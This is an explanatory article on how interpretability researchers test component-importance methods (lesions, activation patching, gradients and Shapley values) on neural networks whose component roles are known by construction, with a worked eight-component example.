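# Testing importance methods on neural networks whose component roles are known by construction

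## What is a network with known component roles, and why test methods on one?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through many simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Researchers often want to know which components of a trained network matter for a given output. A component is any part that researchers can remove or alter separately, such as a neuron, a channel (a group of neurons in an image network that respond to the same pattern at different places), an attention head (a part of a language model that moves information between words) or a whole module.

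Attribution methods, or importance methods, assign numbers to such parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, describes them as measuring the causal importance of upstream variables, such as inputs, for downstream ones, such as a component. Some methods score the pixels or words of the input, and others score the components inside the network. Component scores that take little compute include the size of the component's weights and the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when the component's activity changes slightly.

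A more direct method comes from neurology, where physicians have long inferred what a brain region does from what patients lose when an injury destroys it. A lesion (or ablation) in a neural network switches a component off, or replaces its output with a fixed value or a value from another input. The damage is the resulting change in the network's output. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study of the fruit fly's nervous system, points out that holding a neuron at zero, blocking its outgoing connections and deleting it from the model are different interventions with different consequences.

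### Why a trained network has no answer key

Suppose a method gives one attention head a score of 0.8 and another a score of 0.1. In a trained network, nobody can check those scores, because training adjusted the weights to reduce the error and no engineer decided what each head was for. Hao (2020) argues in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* that the quality of a heatmap, which colours each part of an input by its importance, is hard to judge when nobody understands the network behind it.

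Designing the training data does not guarantee that we know which features a network uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *AttributionLab* that the network may not learn to use all of the designed features and nothing else. Suppose a network is trained on images in which only a shape in the corner determines the label. It may rely on half of the shape, or on an accidental feature of the background. If it relies on the background, a test that expects the corner to be highlighted would fail a method that correctly highlights the background and pass one that is merely biased toward corners.

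Another workaround is to check the ranking with lesions, by removing the top-ranked components and measuring how far performance falls. But the result of a lesion needs interpreting too. Activation patching, a common relative of the lesion, replaces a component's activity during one run of the network with its activity from another run. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) finds that the resulting score mixes the effect through the component itself with interaction effects, i.e. the extent to which that effect depends on the state of other components. The paper demonstrates the problem in GPT-2, an older language model, on a well-studied circuit (the subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour) that picks the right name to end a sentence. Patching there either missed components whose importance depended on other components or inflated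 their scores.

Lesions in trained networks do produce suggestive patterns. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six neurons linked to the word "an" before a vowel. The experimenters switched off the other neurons of the same type in those six layers, apart from some that are always active, and then removed the six one at a time. Whichever one they removed, the model's predictions stayed close to the original, with a mean KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between 0.06 and 0.07. In a different group, linked to copying from the context, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The six neurons may well be redundant and the copying neuron critical, but these labels come from the same lesions whose interpretation is in doubt, so they cannot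 serve as an independent check on lesioning.

### The microprocessor study

The best-known attempt to get an independent check used a computer chip rather than a neural network. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope, reconstructed the wiring of 3,510 transistors, and used it to build a simulator accurate enough to run video games. Electrical engineers understand this chip completely, from single transistors up to the registers that hold data and the unit that does arithmetic, so Jonas and Kording could compare every finding with how the chip actually works.

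"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. The lesion experiment forced the input of each transistor high in turn, which left that transistor permanently "on", and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of the game. Failure to draw the frame counted as a loss of function.

Lesions to 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, lesions to 200 stopped two, and lesions to 186, about one transistor in twenty, stopped exactly one. Lesions to the other 1,565 had no effect. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, but the difference is too small to matter.) A neuroscientist who found cells in a brain that were necessary for only one game, such as Donkey Kong, might well conclude that they were specialized for that game.

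Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". Each transistor on the chip is part of a small general-purpose device, such as an adder, and is not specific to any game. The games that fail without a transistor are only indirect evidence of what it does. They also expect that the pattern would not carry over to other games.

The measurements were sound. With any one of the 186 transistors stuck on, one game fails to start and the other two still start. The mistake was to conclude that a transistor's job is to run a particular game because that game cannot start without it. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if they had been able to isolate a single function, for instance by having the processor repeat the same mathematical operation at every step.

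Their other methods did little better. Five transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none was directly connected with that brightness. Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one signal's past helps to predict another, correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores intermediate results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Nobody could have distinguished the true findings from the false ones without the wiring diagram.

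Jonas and Kording accept that one should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful on brains. Zhang and colleagues reason similarly that an attribution method that is unfaithful in a controlled environment can be unreliable outside it. Failing a controlled test is much stronger evidence against a method than passing is evidence for it, since a method can pass an easy test and still fail on a harder system.

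The chip is limited as a test of importance scores in two ways. The scores can only be checked against a textbook description of modules and what they compute, which does not give the correct score for an individual transistor. The lesion experiment also disabled one transistor at a time, so it cannot show how many of the 1,565 transistors that could be disabled without harm back each other up, and how many were not used while a game was starting. Researchers can avoid both problems by building a network in which they choose each component's role beforehand.

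### Ways to obtain an answer key

The most direct way to build a network with known component roles is to set its weights by hand. Hao did this for four LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time, and Zhang and colleagues did it for their networks and designed the data as well. A compiler can instead translate a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, so that each step of the program has a known location. Researchers can also train a network towards a known structure. In interchange intervention training, they write down a causal model and train the network until swapping its internal values changes the output as that model predicts. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) describes this as a neighbouring line of work. Finally, researchers can implant a new fact in chosen weights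 of an ordinary trained network, but then they know only the location of that fact.

Component roles are known with more certainty in some of these networks than in others. If a person or a compiler set every weight, the structure is certain. Training a network to match a causal model only encourages the structure, so someone has to verify afterwards that it is there.

### Component roles in an eight-component example

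Single importance scores assume that each component has a contribution of its own. The interesting roles are those for which this is false. Tomaszewski built a network of 24 components to cover all of them, and a smaller one with eight components is enough to show how they differ. Its output is a single score:

score = 4·C + 3·(R1 or R2) + 3·(S1 and S2) + 3·T

Each letter stands for a component and equals 1 while that component works and 0 after a lesion. The "or" term equals 1 if at least one of R1 and R2 works, and the "and" term equals 1 only if S1 and S2 both work. The intact network therefore scores 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 13. The formula omits two more components, D and N, because neither contributes anything in the intact network.

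C is a critical component. It makes a large contribution that no other component shares, and lesioning it always causes a 4-point drop.

R1 and R2 are redundant because either one is enough to keep the term at 3. Lesioning just one does no damage, and the network loses 3 points only if both are lesioned. Two bulbs are redundant in the same way if each alone lights a small room well enough to read in.

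S1 and S2 form a complementary pair, which many authors call synergistic. They contribute only when both work. Losing S1 removes the full 3 points, and losing S2 as well removes nothing further.

T is a replaceable component, and D is its standby, an idle copy that can do T's job if the experimenter puts it in T's place. Lesioning T lowers the score to 10, and the score returns to 13 only when the experimenter substitutes D. If D took over automatically, the score would not fall when T failed, and lesions would show T and D as a redundant pair. D is a standby rather than a redundant partner because the network does not use it until the substitution is made.

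N is unconnected. No lesion to it matters, and it cannot stand in for anything.

| Component | Role | Score after lesion | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | critical | 9 | 4 |
| R1 | redundant with R2 | 13 | 0 |
| R2 | redundant with R1 | 13 | 0 |
| S1 | complementary to S2 | 10 | 3 |
| S2 | complementary to S1 | 10 | 3 |
| T | replaceable, working | 10 | 3 |
| D | standby for T | 13 | 0 |
| N | unconnected | 13 | 0 |

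The eight damages add up to 13, which matches the intact score only by coincidence. The single lesions miss the redundant pair's 3 points and count the complementary pair's 3 points twice, so the two errors cancel. Checking only the total would not reveal that the scores for four of the eight components are wrong.

Replaceability is the role that people most easily confuse with something else, usually resemblance. In the fruit-fly simulation of Mahdavi and colleagues, for example, removing neuron 1167 from a published 148-neuron walking circuit raised the loss in the rhythm of the motor neurons from 0.017 to 0.912, which destroys the behaviour. Replacing it with the obvious substitute, the neuron of the same type on the other side of the body, left the loss at 0.912. Neuron 86, which is of another type and which the circuit can do without, lowered the loss to 0.078 when used as the replacement.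 *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) finds a similar gap in transformers, where a measure of how well other pathways can absorb a component's effect had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with a gradient-based importance score and 0.02 with the similarity of attention patterns.

### The pair interaction J

To tell a redundant pair from a complementary one, an experimenter has to lesion both members together. The pair interaction J compares the joint damage with what the two single lesions would predict if the components had nothing to do with each other:

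J(i, j) = damage(i and j together) − damage(i) − damage(j)

For R1 and R2 this is 3 − 0 − 0 = +3. The joint lesion does more harm than the sum of the single lesions because each single lesion leaves the other component working. For S1 and S2 it is 3 − 3 − 3 = −3, because lesioning either one already makes the other useless.

| Pair | Joint damage | Sum of single damages | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | 3 | 0 + 0 | +3 |
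| S1 and S2 | 3 | 3 + 3 | −3 |
| T and D | 3 | 3 + 0 | 0 |
| C and T | 7 | 4 + 3 | 0 |
| S1 and T | 6 | 3 + 3 | 0 |
| R1 and S1 | 3 | 0 + 3 | 0 |
| D and N | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |

The eight components form 28 pairs, and J is zero for all but the R pair and the S pair. Because J is zero for the pair T and D, the standby can be revealed only by a substitution, not by any combination of lesions.

Mahdavi and colleagues report the same kind of measurement from the walking circuit. For neurons 277 and 617, the interaction was −0.89. Removing either one destroys the behaviour, and removing the other as well does almost no further damage, as with S1 and S2. The researchers note that this result is consistent with two neurons in series along one pathway but does not establish that arrangement. The same caution applies to J in general, because J describes how damages combine, and several different wirings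 can produce the same combination.

J also depends on the scale used to measure damage. In the example, damage is a plain difference in score, which is why unrelated components get exactly zero. If the differences were squared, the unrelated pair C and T would get 49 − 16 − 9 = +24, while the truly redundant R pair would get only +9. This matters in practice because many common error measures square the difference. Tomaszewski's measure, for example, averages squared changes in the output probability over many inputs. Before running any method, Tomaszewski verified that the designed roles met preset inequalities on every copy of the network.

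J also measures only two components at a time. Suppose a third component, R3, can do the same job as R1 and R2. Losing any two of the three would then do no damage, so J would be zero for each pair, although losing all three would do 3 points of damage. The formula of Mahdavi and colleagues allows for this by measuring the interaction between two components after others have been removed. With R3 removed, the interaction between R1 and R2 is again +3. It is hard to know which other components to remove first, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly with the size of the network.

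### Conflicting terms and signs

Papers on this subject use the word "synergistic" in opposite senses. Tomaszewski uses it for components that contribute only while both remain active, like S1 and S2, the complementary pair in the example. Mahdavi and colleagues sort neurons into four roles (critical, synergistic, dispensable and inert) and define a synergistic neuron as "individually dispensable, jointly required", which describes the redundant pair, R1 and R2. S1 and S2 would presumably count as critical in their scheme, since each is necessary on its own.

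The same paper also tests its search methods on small artificial functions, using different names for the roles. In a "redundant pair", either neuron is enough, as in the example. In a "jointly necessary" pair, losing either neuron destroys the function. The results section calls this second kind the "jointly required pair", although the paper uses "jointly required" in its definition of the opposite role. The naming doesn't affect the calculations, but a reader who relied on the labels alone would get the roles backwards.

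The word also has a meaning in information theory. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs* (2026) applies it to components in which the integration of information exceeds what the individual parts provide. One can calculate this property from the network's activity without lesioning anything. Whether it picks out the same components as a lesion is a separate empirical question.

The signs are also easy to confuse, because J uses damage while many authors use value, the score that a set of components achieves. They ask how much more two components contribute together than separately. Starting from the intact network, the value interaction is the intact score, minus the score without i, minus the score without j, plus the score without both. This gives 13 − 13 − 13 + 10 = −3 for the redundant pair and 13 − 10 − 10 + 10 = +3 for the complementary pair. Since damage is 13 minus the remaining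 score, J and the value interaction are always equal in size and opposite in sign.

| Usage | Only losing both does damage (R1, R2) | Losing either does all the damage (S1, S2) |
|---|---|---|
| Tomaszewski, and the usage here | redundant | complementary, synergistic |
| Mahdavi and colleagues, roles of neurons | synergistic | critical |
| Mahdavi and colleagues, test functions | redundant | jointly necessary, jointly required |
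| Interaction computed from damage (J) | +3 | −3 |
| Interaction computed from value | −3 | +3 |

Reporting only the size of the interaction would avoid the confusion over signs but lose too much information. Both pairs in the example would get a 3, so the measure could no longer distinguish two components that compensate for each other from two that fail together.

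## What do single-component scores say about redundant, complementary and standby parts?

Measuring J takes lesions of two components at once, and a network has far more pairs of components than components. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Most researchers therefore start with a single-component score, i.e. one number per component. Five such scores are common:

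- Weight magnitude is the size of a component's weights, for instance the sum of their absolute values.
- Activation magnitude is how strongly the component responds, averaged over many inputs.
- Gradient times activation multiplies the component's activity by its gradient. The product estimates the effect of setting the activity to zero, without anyone running the lesion.
- Single-lesion damage is the damage from lesioning that component alone.
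- An activation patching score is the change in the output from patching that component alone.

Weight magnitude and activation magnitude require the least computation, and neither uses the network's output. In the eight-component example, C, R1, R2, S1, S2 and T are all fully active, so activation magnitude gives them the same score. If D is an exact copy of T, its weights are as large as T's, so weight magnitude gives D and T the same score even though D is idle and T is working.

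Weights can still carry some information about a neuron's importance. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and lesioned its neurons one at a time. The further a neuron's incoming weights had moved from their random starting distribution, the more accuracy the network tended to lose without that neuron. But a weight score that agrees with single lesions also misses what they miss. The most damaging single lesion lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while four of the 20 neurons in the first hidden layer barely mattered, and the researchers called those four the top candidates for pruning. They also found that lesioning two neurons together did more harm than the sum of the two single lesions. Some neurons that look safe to prune may therefore belong to a redundant pair.

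The size of a component's contribution is an even worse guide to whether the rest of the network could work without it. In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, the average rank correlation between contribution size and how well other pathways can absorb the component's effect was −0.01 over 861 rankings.

### Lesions and gradients on the eight components

To compare gradients with the single-lesion damages of the eight components, we need a version of the formula that accepts values between 0 and 1. A natural choice is to replace "R1 or R2" with R1 + R2 − R1·R2, and "S1 and S2" with S1·S2. Both agree with the original whenever every component is fully on or fully off. The gradients for the two pairs are then:

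gradient for R1 = 3·(1 − R2)

gradient for S1 = 3·S2

In the intact network, R2 and S2 both equal 1, so the gradient is 0 for R1 and 3 for S1. Every working component has an activity of 1, so multiplying by it doesn't change the gradient. Gradient times activation therefore matches single-lesion damage for all eight components.

That agreement does not confirm the scores, because both are wrong in the same ways. The gradient also misses the redundant pair, counts the complementary pair twice, and does not distinguish D from N.

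### Restoring one component at a time

The redundant pair shows up when the experimenter works in the opposite direction, starting with all eight components lesioned, which gives a score of 0, then switching on one component and recording the gain. R1 alone is enough for its term, so switching it on raises the score by 3. Switching on S1 alone adds nothing because S2 is still off.

| Component | Damage when lesioned in the intact network | Gain when restored in the lesioned network |
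|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 4 |
| R1, R2 | 0 each | 3 each |
| S1, S2 | 3 each | 0 each |
| T | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| N | 0 | 0 |

Gradients follow the same pattern. With everything off, R2 and S2 equal 0, so the gradient is 3 for R1 and 0 for S1. The scores depend much more on the state of the other components during measurement than on the choice between a lesion and a gradient.

Together the two columns separate C, the R pair and the S pair, but they don't separate T from a critical component. C has 4s where T has 3s only because the formula happens to give C a larger coefficient. The columns also don't separate D from N, because no score taken from the intact network can reveal a dormant backup. Tomaszewski built two such standbys into the 24-component network, so the rankings measured there directly test this confusion.

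### Noising and denoising

In language models, researchers usually lesion and restore components by activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". One is the clean prompt and the other is the corrupted prompt. The experimenter runs the model on both and saves the activity of every component.

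Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and overwrites one component's activity with its activity from the corrupted prompt. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component was necessary for the right answer. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and overwrites one component's activity with its activity from the clean prompt. If the answer changes back to "Rome", that component was sufficient to restore it. Noising corresponds to the damage column of the table above, and denoising to the gain column.

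Heimersheim and Nanda analyse two small circuits. In an AND circuit, a later component responds only if both inputs are correct. Noising either input breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one has no effect. In an OR circuit, either input is enough, so noising one has no effect and denoising one restores the behaviour. S1 and S2 form an AND circuit, and R1 and R2 form an OR circuit.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds the ADDER gate, whose inputs add up, as C and T do in the example. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the distinction to sort a real model's connections. It builds one circuit by noising and another by denoising, and classifies the connections that appear in both as ADDER gates.

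*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* concludes that most methods for finding circuits cannot fully recover OR gates because they rely on noising. It also points out that the smallest circuit depends on what the circuit is for. In the eight-component example, the smallest set that scores 13 on its own is C, T, S1, S2 and either R1 or R2. The smallest set whose removal reduces the score to 0 is C, T, R1, R2 and either S1 or S2.

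The layers in real networks add a complication. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Noising detects both components, but denoising detects only the neuron, because its clean activity already contains the result of the head's work. The neuron therefore scores high in both directions, just as C does, although it is useless without the head. This problem does not arise in the example with S1 and S2, because they are separate switches.

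### The interaction term in activation patching

The gap between the two columns of the table is the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the interaction effect, or INT. It takes four runs of the model to measure. Write Y for the output:

noising score = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run, component corrupted)

denoising score = Y(corrupted run, component clean) − Y(corrupted run)

INT = noising score − denoising score

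In the example, the intact network serves as the clean run and the fully lesioned network as the corrupted run. INT is then 0 − 3 = −3 for R1 and R2, 3 − 0 = +3 for S1 and S2, and zero for the other four components.

The derivation is simple subtraction, and the paper's contribution is the interpretation of each part. Denoising measures the effect that travels through the component alone while everything that bypasses it stays corrupted. Noising, the usual way to measure importance in transformers, measures that effect plus INT.

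INT is negative for a redundant component, but J is positive for a redundant pair. INT compares one component with everything that bypasses it, while J compares it with one named partner. The same paper also defines a "cross-interaction" between two components, which equals J.

Transformers make interactions hard to avoid. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so information can always travel around any given component. Later layers then combine the two in ways that are not simple addition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that for a smooth network

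INT = δMᵀ · H · δB

where δM is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δB is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H is the average curvature of the output between the four runs. INT vanishes if the component or its bypass does not change, or if their effects on the output simply add up.

Both conditions occur in practice. When the two prompts differ by a single word, the changes are small, and so is INT. Effects also tend to be additive in transformers built by the compiler Tracr, which stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, INT was practically zero for every component and input pair. Most compiled networks are therefore an easier test of single-component scores than trained networks would be.

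### The evidence from GPT-2

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how much this matters in trained models by ranking attention heads by noising and by denoising, then comparing the rankings. On subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in a singular or plural word, the rank correlation in the smallest GPT-2 was 0.996. In a second task, the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, such as "Anna" after "Anna and Tom went home, and Tom gave the keys to". When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the correlation was 0.919. When it replaced all the names with new ones, the correlation dropped to 0.509, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

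The disagreements follow a pattern in which name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, rank lower by noising than by denoising. The strongest name mover had a denoising score of 2.575 but a noising score of only 0.294, measured as the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. It ranked first by denoising and twelfth by noising. Another name mover fell from second place to 142nd out of 144. Ranking these heads by noising alone would have meant dismissing one of the main parts of the circuit.

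Other heads detect that a name has occurred twice and pass this information on. One of them had a noising score of 1.082, the second highest, and a denoising score of 0.020. Like S1 and S2, such heads contribute little unless other heads are working too. Switching from noising to denoising therefore identifies the name movers that noising missed, but misses most of the heads they depend on.

INT is less informative about roles in GPT-2 than in the eight-component example. Four backup heads behave like name movers and have a negative INT, which suggests that they are redundant with the name movers. But lesioning all the name movers hardly changed the effect of three of these backup heads, with a cross-interaction of at most 0.02. The same lesion raised the noising score of a different backup head from 0.05 to 0.31, even though its INT is close to zero (−0.07). A negative INT shows that a head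 matters less when the rest of the model has the clean input, but it doesn't identify which other component is responsible.

Lesioning components together does identify the partner. In a task where GPT-2 has to complete a year with a later one, lesioning one early block of neurons caused damage of 0.374, and lesioning another caused 0.517. Lesioning both caused 1.107, which exceeds the sum of the two by 0.216 (J = +0.216). The two blocks partly overlap in function, although lesioning either one alone still does clear damage.

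The roles of the heads in the name task were also inferred from lesions, although the researchers who first mapped that circuit found the backup heads by lesioning whole groups of heads. The GPT-2 results are strong evidence that the two patching scores disagree, but weaker evidence about which score is right for a particular head.

### When the gradient misses a lesion

Patching needs at least one run of the model for every component. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to test in Chinchilla 70B, since each neuron counts separately at each token. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the noising effects at once:

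estimated effect = (corrupted activity − clean activity) × gradient on the clean prompt

This takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients. It assumes that the output changes linearly as the activity moves from one value to the other. The eight-component formula satisfies that assumption for each component, which is why the gradient matched the lesion there. Kramár and colleagues found two common ways it fails.

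One is saturation. Suppose C contributed 4·min(1, 2C) instead of 4·C. The contribution would reach 4 at C = 0.5 and stay there, so at C = 1 the gradient would be zero and C would look like N, although lesioning C would still remove 4 points. In a transformer this often happens when an attention head already gives almost all of its attention to one token. Kramár and colleagues correct for it by recalculating the attention exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

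The other is cancellation, which happens when a component affects the output directly and also through later components that push the other way. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. A 10 per cent error in the indirect effect can turn −9 into −9.9, which makes the total 0.1, a tenth of its true value. The remedy is to block the gradient at one layer, recalculate the estimates, repeat this for every layer and average the absolute values. Blocking a layer removes the indirect effects that pass through it, so they can't cancel the remaining effects.

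Attribution patching with both corrections is called AtP*. In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any other fast method tested, and the corrections recovered many of the important components it had missed. Averaging over many prompts reduced the gain from blocking layers, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

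However, these tests compared estimates with the noising score itself, so even a perfect estimate would give R1 and R2 a 0. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that noising gives less weight to a component when later components compensate for its loss, and that this may hide false negatives that their tests do not count.

### What to put in a lesioned component's place

A lesion score also depends on the replacement value. Suppose a component outputs 3 on every input and the network adds that 3 to its score. Replacing the output with zero lowers the network's score by 3 points. Replacing it with its average, or with its value on another random input, leaves the score unchanged. The component therefore matters if we are asking about everything it supplies, but not if we are asking only about the information it carries about the input.

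*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of harm caused by ablating a component. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the rest of the network treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson want to measure only the effect of deletion. Replacing a component's activity with its average can cause spoofing, as can replacing it with zero. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of two neurons whose joint activity always lies on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, a state the network never produces.

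To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement value that does the least damage on average. By definition, no other replacement that is independent of the input can do less. On the name task in GPT-2, for the median component, the damage under this optimal replacement was 11.1 per cent of the damage under zero replacement, 17.7 per cent of that under random resampling and 33.0 per cent of that under averaging. They attribute the remainder to spoofing. If they are right, most of a typical zero-lesion score reflects the choice of zero.

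The ranking also changes with the replacement method. Li and Janson compared each method with patching from a matched prompt in which random new names replaced the original ones. Optimal replacement had a rank correlation of 0.907 with that benchmark, resampling 0.828, averaging 0.825 and zero replacement 0.590.

The choice of corrupted prompt also determines the replacement value. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden finds components that handle the leader's identity but misses those that work out that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for a country. In the name task, the head that ranked second by noising when the corrupted prompt had all new names fell out of the top 26 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names.

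A better replacement value does not reveal redundant components, though. Lesioning R1 with a replacement value of zero does no damage, and the optimal value cannot do more.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long discussed the reason R1 and R2 score zero. Lesion experiments rely on a counterfactual theory of causation, which David Hume stated in 1748 and David Lewis formalized in 1973. In this theory, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Mueller, who later co-wrote the paper on interaction effects, applies the standard objections against this theory to neural networks.

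Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still break if either rock were taken away, so the counterfactual test implies that neither rock broke it, which is absurd. This is called overdetermination, and R1 and R2 are an exact example of it.

In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Backup heads work this way, taking over when another head fails. If the backup were perfect, lesioning either head alone would do no damage, and the two would look just like R1 and R2. Mueller writes that ordinary lesions would find the first cause and miss the backup, which happens in real models because their backups are imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, leaving 30 per cent visible.

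Neither story covers D, since Billy's rock needs no help to break the bottle if Suzy misses.

One objection to Mueller is that a redundant component should still get at least a small score, because effects in neural networks come in degrees. Mueller answers that researchers usually discard scores below a threshold, so the small score is treated as zero. Another objection is that missing a few components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. But networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the search would then systematically miss those kinds.

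It is less clear how often this happens in large language models. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in one, and that when an effect has several causes, their contributions usually add up, so each can be detected. The two blocks of neurons in the year task fit that description, because disrupting either one alone did measurable damage. The six neurons linked to the word "an" are a better candidate for true redundancy.

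Lesions scored on the final output can also miss components that matter only to other components. In Pythia 70M, a small language model, earlier work had found a feature that promotes the next item in a list, but not how the model built that feature. Mueller measured the effect of lesions on the feature instead of on the output, and found a chain in which early features detect numbers, later ones detect lists of numbers, and even later ones detect increasing lists.

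Mueller's main remedy is to switch active components off and inactive ones on, and to keep any component for which either change has an effect. In the eight-component example, this keeps C, T and both pairs and drops D and N. Mueller also recommends more varied inputs. A neuron that detects geography and one that detects politics may both raise the probability of country names, and look redundant until the experimenter tries inputs that involve only one of the subjects. A further proposal is to develop methods on small models with overdetermination and preemption built in.

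Only a search over every combination of components is guaranteed to find the full mechanism. Eight components have 256 combinations, but 144 attention heads have more than 10⁴³. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, which adds the component with the largest effect at each step. On the example, a greedy search by lesions removes C, then T and one of the S pair, and stops at a score of 3 because no further single lesion lowers it. A greedy search by restoration switches on C, T and one of the R pair, and stops at a score of 10. Together, the two searches miss one member of each pair.

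## Can Shapley values and interaction scores tell the roles apart?

R1 scores 0 by lesioning and 3 by restoration because its effect depends on whether R2 is working. One remedy is to measure each component in every possible state of the others and average the results, as the Shapley value does. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants.

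### One fair number per component

Suppose we start with all eight components off and switch them on one at a time, noting how much the score rises at each step. We then repeat this for every possible order, of which there are 8! = 40,320. A component's Shapley value is its average rise over all the orders. As a formula:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of components, v(S) is the score when only the components in S work, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The factorial weight is the fraction of component orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

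C adds 4 points whenever it comes on and T adds 3, so their Shapley values are 4 and 3. R1 adds 3 points if it comes on before R2 and nothing if it comes on after R2. Each case happens in half of the orders, so R1's value is 1.5. S1 adds nothing if it comes on before S2 and 3 points if it comes on after S2, so its value is also 1.5. R2 and S2 have values of 1.5 for the same reasons. D and N never add anything, so their values are 0.

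These values add up to 13, the intact score. Unlike single-lesion damages, Shapley values always add up this way, because the rises within each order add up to the full increase from 0 to 13.

The redundant pair therefore gets credit for its 3 points, and the complementary pair is no longer counted twice. But R1, R2, S1 and S2 now all score 1.5, because averaging removes the contrast that distinguished the two pairs. R1's score is halfway between 0 from lesioning and 3 from restoring, and S1's is halfway between 3 from lesioning and 0 from restoring.

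A different average would not help, as long as it is fair in the usual sense. Game theorists derive the Shapley value from four requirements:

- Components that make the same contributions get the same score.
- A component that never contributes gets zero.
- The scores add up to the total.
- If the total is a sum of separate terms, each component's score is the sum of its scores for those terms.

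The "or" term is worth 3 points in the intact network, and R1 and R2 contribute to it equally, so any score that meets the four requirements must give each of them 1.5. The same reasoning applies to S1 and S2 in the "and" term, so all four components get 1.5.

Integrated gradients, a widely used gradient method, arrives at the same numbers by another route. It raises all the components together from 0 to 1 and averages the gradient along the way. With the gates written as r1 + r2 − r1·r2 and s1·s2, and every component at level a, the gradients are:

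gradient for R1 = 3·(1 − a)

gradient for S1 = 3·a

The values for R1 and S1 both average 1.5 as a goes from 0 to 1. Averaging corrects the zero that R1 received from the ordinary gradient, but it doesn't distinguish R1 from S1.

Whether integrated gradients agrees with the Shapley value depends on what the formula outputs for states between off and on. Suppose we write the "and" gate as s1²·s2. This leaves the output unchanged whenever every component is fully on or fully off, but the gradient becomes 6a² for S1 and 3a² for S2. Integrated gradients then gives S1 a score of 2 and S2 a score of 1. Their Shapley values remain 1.5 each, since the Shapley value uses only the fully on and fully off states.

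### A signed number for each pair

To distinguish the two pairs, we need a score for the pair itself. Take a context S, meaning the set of other components that are working, and compare what i and j add together with what they add separately:

interaction in context S = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over all contexts S, weighting each by |S|! · (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!. If i and j are always turned on together, this weight is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before the pair.

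For R1 and R2, the interaction is 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3 in every context, so the index is −3. For S1 and S2, it is 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +3 in every context, so the index is +3. The index is 0 for the other 26 pairs. Its sign is opposite to that of J because it measures interaction in value.

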